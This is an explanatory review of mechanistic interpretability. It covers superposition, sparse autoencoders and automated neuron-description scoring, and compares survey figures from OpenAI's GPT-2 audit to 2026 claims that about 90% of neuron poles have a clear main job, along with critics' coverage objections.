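# How often clear structure is found inside neural networks

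## Neurons, features and what counts as clear structure

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the parts inside it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure changes little by little until the network does its task well. Nobody designs the parts inside, so researchers have to find whatever organisation results from training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test whether the description is right. How often the work succeeds depends on what a researcher takes as a part and which test the description has to pass.

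### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block has several "heads" that work in parallel and move information between token positions. The MLP block then works on each position separately.

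The residual stream is the running vector that connects the blocks. Each block takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

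The neurons are in the MLP blocks. Each one multiplies the numbers in the residual stream by its own input weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function, ReLU, keeps a positive total and turns a negative one into zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. (Researchers also use "activation" for the list of these numbers across a whole layer.) The neuron then multiplies its own fixed output vector by this number and adds the result to the stream. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

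It makes sense to ask what a particular neuron stands for because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which sets the neurons apart from all other directions in the space of possible activations. The coordinates of the residual stream are not special in this way. If the whole stream were rotated, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, the network would behave identically.

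### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is easiest to interpret when it is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to a single thing, but polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Labelling it a Korean-text neuron would miss its responses to the other three.

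One proposed explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out in detail. It concerns features, the properties of the input that the network itself represents: that a passage is in French, say, or that an image contains a curve. The hypothesis assumes that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that a layer's activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

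x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the activation vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant offset. The assumption that features are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Superposition is the further assumption that there are more features than dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so some features must overlap, and a reading along one direction picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. Interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that nearly all the f's are zero on any one input, because overlapping features are then seldom present together.

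Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyze the smallest possible case, in which a single number carries two features. Each feature is on (1) or off (0), independently of the other, with probability p of being on. The network stores the first minus the second, h = f₁ − f₂. Decoding a positive h as feature 1 being on and a negative h as feature 2 being on gives the right answer unless both are on and cancel, which happens with probability p². If each feature is on one time in a hundred, this code fails on one input in ten thousand, whereas storing only feature 1 would fail on one in a hundred. The decoder has to be nonlinear, because the best linear estimate of either feature from h captures only half of its variance, however rare the features are.

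Three features fit into a plane in a similar way, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When only one is on, reading along either of the other two directions gives a negative value, which ReLU sets to zero. When all three are on equally, their contributions cancel to zero, so no readout of any kind can distinguish this case from one where all three are off.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, then each neuron responds to both features, even though the directions don't overlap and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition without reference to neurons, by whether the feature directions overlap and whether a decoder can still recover each feature. Researchers disagree about how far superposition accounts for the polysemantic neurons in real networks.

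"Feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues weighed three working definitions in the *Toy Models* paper without committing firmly to any of them, and Sharkey and colleagues still list the nature of features among the field's most significant open questions. As a result, nobody knows how many features a given network has, so researchers cannot compare the number they have found with a known total.

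### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer's activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, a researcher can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a much simpler network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few active units out of a large set. The researcher runs a lot of text through the network under study, records the activation vectors at one point in it, and trains the autoencoder on them. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion vectors for a one-layer model.

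The encoder comes first. In the standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, it computes

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

where E is a matrix of learned weights and b and c are learned constants. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent. Researchers often prefer "latent" to "feature" here, since a latent is only a candidate for a feature of the network, and nothing guarantees a match. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

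x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of the matrix D is one latent's direction, so this is the superposition formula with learned directions in place of the unknown true ones. The full set of latents is the dictionary, which is much larger than the vector it rebuilds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. These dictionaries had 73,728 latents, 32 times the width of the residual stream, with a target of 80 to 320 active latents per token.

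Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make a loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which grows with total latent activation and so pushes most latents to zero. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without a constraint of this kind, the autoencoder could reproduce its input without separating anything. The researcher chooses λ, and a higher value gives fewer active latents but a poorer reconstruction.

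The L1 penalty increases with the size of each activation, so it also reduces the latents that should be active below their proper values. Gao and colleagues avoid this with TopK, z = TopK(E(x − b)), which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents in advance, and the loss needs only the squared error.

Mathematicians have stronger methods than sparse autoencoders for finding sparse sums. Bricken and colleagues did not use them, partly because they do not scale easily to billions of examples and partly because they might extract features that the network itself cannot. A sparse autoencoder is built much like an MLP block, so the two should have a similar ability to extract features.

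Two standard measurements go with a dictionary. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average. A value of 0 means the autoencoder does no better than the average, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. High values are easier to come by than they look. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible vector a latent of its own, and it would contain no structure at all.

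Dead latents are those that never activate. In practice, Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. One remedy, which Bricken and colleagues used, is to reset dead latents at intervals during training so that they point towards inputs the autoencoder currently reconstructs badly. The count depends on the text as well as the dictionary, so a latent for Hebrew script will look dead in a sample that contains no Hebrew.

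An autoencoder is trained to compress a network's activations. Its loss doesn't measure whether a person can interpret a latent or whether the rest of the network uses it, so both have to be tested separately.

### Descriptions and their scores

In the oldest test, a person looks at passages on which a unit is active, forms a hypothesis and rates it. Bricken and colleagues wrote a 14-point rubric for this. A blinded annotator could give up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fit it, 3 for whether the tokens that the unit makes more likely also fit, and 3 for how specific it is. A further point was available when the output effects were mixed. The annotator saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths. This matters because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to someone who sees only the strongest examples.

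People cannot rate millions of latents, so most surveys hand the work to language models. In the pipeline that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built, an explainer model receives 40 short passages with the activating tokens marked and writes a brief description. A scorer model then receives only the description, together with new passages, and has to work out where the unit is active. How well it does is the automated interpretation score. There are several ways to set the task:

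- In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the unit activates on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced this approach in 2023.
- In detection, the scorer reads a whole passage and decides whether the unit is active anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passage carry marks, and the scorer decides whether they are the tokens on which the unit is active.

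Detection and fuzzing take less compute than simulation, and they can disagree. For example, a latent might be active on the word "bank" only in writing about finance, but have the description "the word bank". This description would score well in fuzzing, because it leads the scorer to the right token, but worse in detection, because the scorer would also accept passages about rivers.

That description has good recall and poor precision. Recall is the share of the unit's activations that the description covers, and precision is the share of the cases it covers in which the unit is active. A score based mostly on strongly activating passages favors recall, so vague descriptions can score well. Control experiments with random networks reveal deeper problems with these scores.

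All of these tasks deal with what makes a unit active. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their explanations did not cover a neuron's downstream effects. They gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or add one to a count of sentences, and the same description would fit both. To test descriptions of a unit's effects, Paulo and colleagues added intervention scoring, in which the researcher alters the unit while the network generates text and checks whether the resulting text makes the proposed description more likely.

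### Describable, stable, used

"Clear structure" can mean at least three things, and published rates of success often concern only one of them.

A unit is describable if a short description fits its activity. The scores above measure this.

A unit is stable if it reappears when the work is repeated. Researchers measure a latent's stability by training the dictionary again from different seeds, the numbers that set the random starting values, and checking how often the latent reappears. They usually count it as reappearing if its direction and that of a latent in the new dictionary have a cosine similarity above a chosen cut-off below 1. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. A more demanding test retrains the network too. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers that differed only in their seed, fitted a dictionary to each, and looked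 in the second for the latent whose activations correlated best with those of a given latent in the first.

A unit is used if the network's output depends on it. The basic test is ablation, which means switching the unit off to see what changes. To ablate a latent, Bricken and colleagues run the network up to the latent's layer, subtract the latent's direction multiplied by its current activation, run the rest of the network, and record how the probability of each actual next token changes. They also hold a latent at a high value and read the text the network then generates. A circuit is a set of connected units said to carry out one behaviour together.

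A unit can pass any of these tests and fail another. Activations reflect the data as well as the network, so a latent may closely track a property of the text, and be described very well, even though no later layer uses it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests each description separately in an observational mode, which checks whether the neuron is active when the concept is present, and an intervention mode, which checks whether the concept affects the output through the neuron.

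A latent can also have a clear effect on the model's output without having a clear trigger. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Latents can also differ between training runs. One run might learn a single latent for legal writing while another learns separate latents for contracts and court opinions. All three would be easy to describe, but under a strict matching rule none of them might count as recurring. Recurrence is also weak evidence that the model uses a latent, since a strong pattern in the data can produce the same latent every time.

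Shi and colleagues grade claims about features more finely, on six levels. The first and weakest claim is that the activations carry some information about the feature. The second is that a stated kind of decoder can read the feature accurately, the third is that a method has recovered its actual direction, and the fourth is that a reconstruction can replace the real activations without changing behaviour. The fifth is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the proposed route. The sixth and strongest is that an account in terms of features correctly predicts the results of new interventions. Faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation or circuit reproduces what the network does, belongs to the upper levels. A good description in words is not one of the levels, and a high description score does not determine which level a feature reaches.

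### What a success rate is a rate of

Even with the test fixed, a percentage means little without its denominator. In a hypothetical dictionary of 10,000 latents, 2,000 never fire on the text sample, and 6,000 of the remaining 8,000 get a good description. When the researcher retrains the dictionary from a new seed, 2,400 of those 6,000 reappear.

| Latents counted as successes | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
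| 6,000 with a good description | 8,000 that fire | 75% |
| 6,000 with a good description | all 10,000 | 60% |
| 2,400 with a good description that also return | all 10,000 | 24% |

All three figures are correct, and a paper could report any of them as its success rate. Leaving out the latents that never activated on the text sample is defensible, because there is nothing to describe, but it hides the fact that a fifth of the dictionary went unused. A larger sample might also activate some of them and change the figure.

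Counting latents also gives each one equal weight, regardless of how often it fires. Suppose that each of the 6,000 described latents fires on one token in 10,000, while each of the 2,000 live latents without a description fires on one token in 100. An average token then has about 0.6 described latents active and 20 undescribed ones. In this case, 75% of the live latents have descriptions, but only about 3% of those active on an average token do.

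A rate also needs to be compared with the rate for a null model, such as a network with random weights, which has no learned structure to find. If the same procedure gave good descriptions to 70% of the live latents from a random network, a rate of 75% for the trained network would be weak evidence that training had produced anything describable.

Coverage is the share of a network's units, knowledge or behaviour that the explanations found so far account for. Its denominator is the most important one and the hardest to establish. The number of latents in a dictionary is a poor substitute, because the researcher chooses it. A partial alternative is to replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measure how much worse the network predicts text. This shows how much of the layer's function the dictionary preserves, but it includes the contribution of latents that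 nobody can describe. Bricken and colleagues said the question they were least able to answer was how fully their features explained a layer.

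## Surveys of single neurons

The share of neurons that researchers count as interpretable has risen from under 2% in 2023 to about 90% in 2026. Nick Cammarata started the OpenAI survey that produced the first figure and, as a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, reported the second in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). The networks studied changed in those three years, but so did the tools, the unit counted and the standard a neuron had to meet.

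### OpenAI's survey of GPT-2

OpenAI applied the simulation test to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, using GPT-4 to write and score the descriptions. More than 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the description covered most of the neuron's strongest activity. Cammarata gives 1.7% as the result of the project's most generous measure, which would be about 5,200 neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average score of 0.151.

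A neuron may score low because it has no simple pattern, because GPT-4 missed the pattern, or because GPT-4 described the pattern correctly but made poor predictions from the description. OpenAI had evidence that the tools caused some of the low scores. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and when GPT-4 revised its descriptions after generating possible counterexamples. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and the researchers found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 had failed to explain.

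A high score did not guarantee that a description was correct, either. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Chris Potts of Stanford University and colleagues audited OpenAI's descriptions and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates. In the intervention tests, the neurons had little or no causal role in how the model handled the concepts the descriptions named. So the 1.7% probably left out neurons with a simple pattern that GPT-4 missed, and may have included neurons with wrong descriptions.

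Other results from the same period also made neurons look unpromising. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 in blinded human ratings. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in 2021 that a neuron's apparent meaning changes with the dataset. This can happen because researchers usually judge a neuron by the passages that activate it most in one collection of text. For example, a neuron that responds to a number followed by a unit would seem to respond to ingredients if the collection contained recipes, and to measurements if it contained physics papers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list this instability among the reasons the field moved away from neurons.

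### Transluce's descriptions of every neuron in Llama

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, repeated the exercise in 2024 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta. Like most current language models, it has gated neurons. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the vector in the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It leaves large positive totals almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the left-hand factor works as a gate. When the gate is open and u · x is negative, the activation is negative, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream instead of adding it.

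A neuron can activate positively on one kind of text and negatively on another. For one neuron in Llama, the passages with the highest activations mention the eastern Sierra and the East Coast, while those with the lowest mention Portland and Puget Sound. Choi and colleagues described both the positive and negative activations of all 458,752 neurons in the model, which cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

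Their most effective improvement was to generate more candidate descriptions. An explainer model wrote 25 for each pole, a simulator scored them, and the highest-scoring one went into the database. Choi and colleagues show five candidates for one neuron in the last layer. Four are vague or wrong, such as "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", and score between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth lists word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scores 0.86. A survey with only one description per neuron could easily have counted this neuron as unexplained.

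To compare the automated descriptions with human work, Choi and colleagues had an expert co-author describe one pole of each of 100 randomly chosen neurons. The automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55. The expert could see the score and revise, but wrote only about three drafts per neuron, against 25 for the machine. The simulator had also been trained on similar automated descriptions, so it may have worked better with their style.

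Choi and colleagues checked for this by scoring the same descriptions of the same neurons with a different simulator, a larger language model that had no special training for the task. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones. Changing the simulator lowered the automated average by 0.23, far more than the difference between the automated and human descriptions. An average score therefore depends on the simulator as well as the neurons.

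The scores also vary widely around the averages. In layers 14 to 18 and in layers 30 and 31, their distribution has two peaks, so these layers contain one group of neurons with good descriptions and another with poor ones. Of every 25 passages used for scoring, 20 came from the top of the neuron's activation range, but Choi and colleagues sometimes saw neurons affect the model's behaviour at activations well below that. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content.

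### Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence and that researchers can study most neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder. Part of the evidence comes from image-recognition networks that Cammarata retrained. For language models, the main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, and many of these also have minor offshoots related to it. About 7% do two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the other 2–4%. The essay also includes similar results for other models, including some with trillions of parameters.

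These are percentages of poles, and the figure for whole neurons can't be higher. If 90% of poles have one main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron are exceptions. The two jobs could still be unrelated, so fewer neurons would pass if a rater asked for one meaning per neuron, as OpenAI's survey in effect did. Counting poles is reasonable for a gated neuron, since its two signs have opposite effects on the residual stream, but it is an easier test than asking for one meaning per neuron.

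Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on other choices, including how far down a neuron's activation range to look. Qwen3-32B has a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. If weak activations count, these neurons respond to several things. Cammarata finds that looking further down the range mostly adds related things and seldom makes a neuron illegible.

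*Neurons Speak in Ranges* describes the same phenomenon less favourably. It found that, in various language models, even the neurons most closely tied to a particular concept were consistently polysemantic. Each concept tended to produce activations of its own typical size, with little overlap between concepts. A researcher who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would therefore see one concept and call the neuron clean, even though its full range covers several. Both findings can be right because they use different thresholds.

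The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The essay calls this recursive generalization. Someone who knows the neuron's history can see why these inputs belong together, but someone who sees only the finished neuron, responding to letter fragments in some passages and home repairs in others, might reasonably call it polysemantic. Cammarata thinks why things share a neuron matters more than whether they count as one thing or two.

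Errors in the tools can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated because the tool used only the preceding text, but they came just before the word "boat". In small sets that Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of the cases were not arbitrary mixtures. This is a different standard from having one main job, since a neuron with two related jobs would pass it. Cammarata considered omitting the single score but kept it because early readers wanted a rough number.

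### Strong activations and their descriptions

The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaces some of this judgment with measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. One further expert, the shared expert, processes every token.

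Tigges and colleagues first tested how many activations the model needs. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, leaving the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, this would be an increase of 0.058, which typically lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 6%. They call the effect on the model's capabilities modest.

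This result supports judging neurons by their strong activations, since most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If the model had relied heavily on weak activations, which are the hardest to describe, that would have been a serious problem for Cammarata's audit. Activations that followed a bell curve would not show the same result. The strongest 7.8% would account for only about 38% of the total squared activation, and dropping the rest would remove most of the signal.

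Next, Tigges and colleagues examine how many different things a neuron does. They trace which earlier neurons drove a given activation and which later parts of the network it affected. They cluster these small circuits and call each cluster a mode. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most neurons have either one mode or one with a far larger causal effect than the others.

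Two passages on unrelated topics belong to the same mode if the network processes them through the same connections, and a rare mode hardly counts if it has little effect on the output. Both parts of this definition lower the number of neurons that look polysemantic. They are defensible because they depend on what the network computes rather than on what a reader finds similar, but "the majority" under this definition does not confirm the 90% in Cammarata's essay. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

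Their tests of written descriptions most resemble the older surveys. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. A second model then used the description in several tasks.

In the detection task, the second model judged from the description whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time. The task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. If a neuron fires on Gothic cathedrals, the description "European history" would still separate its passages from most of the web. Choi and colleagues had found with their own tool that steering a model needs more precision than this.

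Accuracy on a test like this is also a poor guide to how well the judge can detect rare firing in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 real cases and raise about 5,000 false alarms. The neuron would have fired strongly in only about 2% of the passages the judge picked out.

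A similar test gave a much lower figure for an ordinary network. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons using the contexts that activated them most strongly. It then used each description to sort 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron, so guessing would score 0.5. The paper mainly tested a new kind of network that allows few neurons to be active at once, which scored 0.866. This was 43% better than an ordinary dense network with the same loss, which implies that the ordinary network scored about 0.61. The test included weaker activations, used different networks and relied on a small explainer model from 2024 that ran no experiments. Any of these could explain part of the difference between 61% and 95%.

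The simulation task in Tigges and colleagues' paper is harder, because it tests the description inside the network. They ablate a neuron, which damages the network's predictions, and then put back activations that a model has simulated from the description, token by token. In the neuron's high range, the simulated activations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone, which may be less than the full damage. If the best possible restoration undid 80% of the full damage, for example, the simulated activations would have undone 58% of it.

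In another task, a model used the description to write new text to activate the neuron. It produced passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that causes the neurons to fire, rather than just summarising the examples they were based on. However, the evidence concerns only the strongest activations, where a neuron is usually easiest to describe.

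### Neurons compared with other directions

Tests like these need a null model. As a baseline for their analysis of modes, Tigges and colleagues include random directions, which are mixtures of many neurons in arbitrary proportions, and analyse each as if it were a neuron. If random directions also had one dominant mode each, then a dominant mode would not be evidence that neurons are special, because the clustering method would be producing it. The paper's headline figures of 2.9%, 95% and 73% are not differences from such a baseline. The detection task uses random text as negative examples for a real neuron, which doesn't show how well the same agents could describe a direction the network doesn't use.

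Other directions in a layer's activations can also be easier to interpret than single neurons. In AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. In another image network, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) took 100 random neurons and 100 random latents from a sparse autoencoder, generated four images for each, and had a model rate how clearly the images shared a concept. The neurons averaged 2.24 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the latents scored substantially higher.

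Results for language models are more favourable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and used the neurons to trace circuits. This suggests that an explanation can use about as few neurons as autoencoder features, but it doesn't show that a person would find each neuron as clear.

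### What a neuron adds to the output

The older surveys all describe what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap, who worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied the neuron's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They call the neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because the context determines when and how strongly it acts, but its output always lies along the same line.

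They read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a technique for finding which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later vector changes when each number in an earlier one changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to get a single linear map for each layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). Some positions contribute a lot of noise, so the readings are imperfect.

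One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why it matters to examine a neuron's effect on the output. It is active in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. Someone who looked only at these inputs might take it for a polysemantic neuron that mixes computer security with religion. The automated description of when it activates, from Choi and colleagues' project, doesn't mention the name.

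Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Part of this clear structure in neurons' outputs comes from the architecture. A neuron's contribution is always the same vector, apart from its sign and size, so it cannot add one thing in one context and something quite different in another. The vector itself could still have blended unrelated concepts, but the experiment found that it rarely did.

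The 1% is a share of sampled cases, so it isn't directly comparable with Cammarata's share of poles. The other 99% don't necessarily each add one clear concept, because some contributions may have no readable concept. A neuron with a simple output can also have a complicated trigger, so a researcher may know that a neuron adds "John" without knowing all the situations in which it will do so.

Shone and Dunlap also tested two other common objections to studying individual neurons. One is that each layer might use its own code, which would make neurons from different layers impossible to compare. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The other objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that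 those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran the experiment in reverse on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within that limit.

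In all four families of dense models, meaning models without experts, the share of neurons needed falls as the models grow. In Google's Gemma 3 family it drops from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rises:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
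| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Depth accounts for some of the increase. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the average number of neurons needed per layer rises about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600. Even if each neuron is clear, that is still a lot of them to examine to explain how the model arrived at a single token.

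The shares in the dense Gemma models are also well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept, partly because they left the shared expert out of their count. inneratom-ai calculates that their model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is included (320 + 512 = 832 out of 4,608, if the shared expert has 512 neurons). When inneratom-ai ranked all of these neurons together instead of keeping the whole shared expert, it had to keep 12% of them to stay within the same loss. By this measure the model is still sparser than the dense models, but by less than the 7.8% figure suggests.

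The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives only tokens from legal documents, the strongest activations of its neurons will all fall on legal terms, even if the neurons would respond to many other things. To check for this, inneratom-ai took two mixture-of-experts models and grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting of the tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. In that model, the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the same explanation may not apply.

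None of this directly contradicts the 90% figure, because how many neurons a model needs is a separate question from whether each one has a main job. To test that figure, inneratom-ai plans a further study in which it will label neurons.

### Why the counts rose

The surveys differ in what they count and in what counts as a success:

| Work | What it counts | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
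| OpenAI | neurons in GPT-2 XL | a simulation score of at least 0.8 | about 0.3% |
| Cammarata | neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | one main job, with related offshoots allowed | roughly 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | one mode, or one that far outweighs the rest | a majority |
| Shone and Dunlap | sampled contributions to the output | no blend of two unrelated concepts | about 99% or more |

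Separating the causes would require applying one procedure to both the old and the new models. The closest thing to this is Choi and colleagues' check with the untuned simulator, which used OpenAI's prompting method. The average score was 0.38 for Llama, against 0.151 for GPT-2. This is an improvement, though the model, the text and the explainer all changed at once. It is also much smaller than the jump from 1.7% to 90%, and a score of 0.38 is far below OpenAI's threshold of 0.8.

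Explainers have improved a great deal since 2024, and an agent that can run experiments on a neuron will find patterns that GPT-4 could not have found from a list of examples. But much of the rise probably comes from the change of standard. OpenAI's score required a short description to predict how strongly a neuron fires on each token. A neuron can respond mainly to one thing and still score poorly, because the strength of its response varies in ways that the description leaves out. The Titanic neuron might fire more strongly on the sinking than on the ship's construction, and a simulator given only the description "the Titanic" could not predict the difference.

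Cammarata's standard is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether a neuron makes sense, while OpenAI's is closer to what an auditor would need to replace the neuron with its description. Tigges and colleagues' simulation task falls between the two, and its 73% result suggests that current descriptions capture much of what strong activations do. The evidence supports the claim that most neurons in recent language models have a main theme that a person can recognise in their strong activations, which is a more limited claim than the 90% alone would suggest. It is much less certain how precisely a short description can capture the rest of a neuron's activity.

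### Ninety percent of neurons, 0.01% of the workings

Cammarata's essay drew both praise and criticism from researchers. *MIT Technology Review* collected their reactions, and the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised them on October 19. Potts, who had co-written the audit of OpenAI's descriptions, said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture of interpretability.

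Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

Potts's remark came before Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap published their measurements in November, and it fits the essay's preliminary audits better than it fits those papers. Such results affect Hilton's objection less, because it concerns coverage. The 90% is the share of poles with a recognisable main job, while the 0.01% is a judgment about how much of a model's whole computation people can explain. *Media Monitor* gives no calculation for the 0.01%.

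A rough count shows how both could be true of the same model. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, which form about 102 billion pairs in different layers. Each pair is directly connected through the residual stream, since the earlier neuron adds a vector to the stream and the later one reads from it. If researchers had perfectly described every neuron and worked out how each one interacts with its ten most important partners, they would still have described at most 4.6 million connections, or about 0.0045% of the total.

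Most of the connections in this count are probably too weak to matter, and weighting each one by its effect would give a much higher percentage. But the count also leaves out the attention heads and ignores that the effect of one connection can depend on what many other neurons are doing at the time, and both omissions make the percentage too high. There is no agreed way to weigh these factors, so any single percentage for how much of a model people understand depends partly on what is included in the total.

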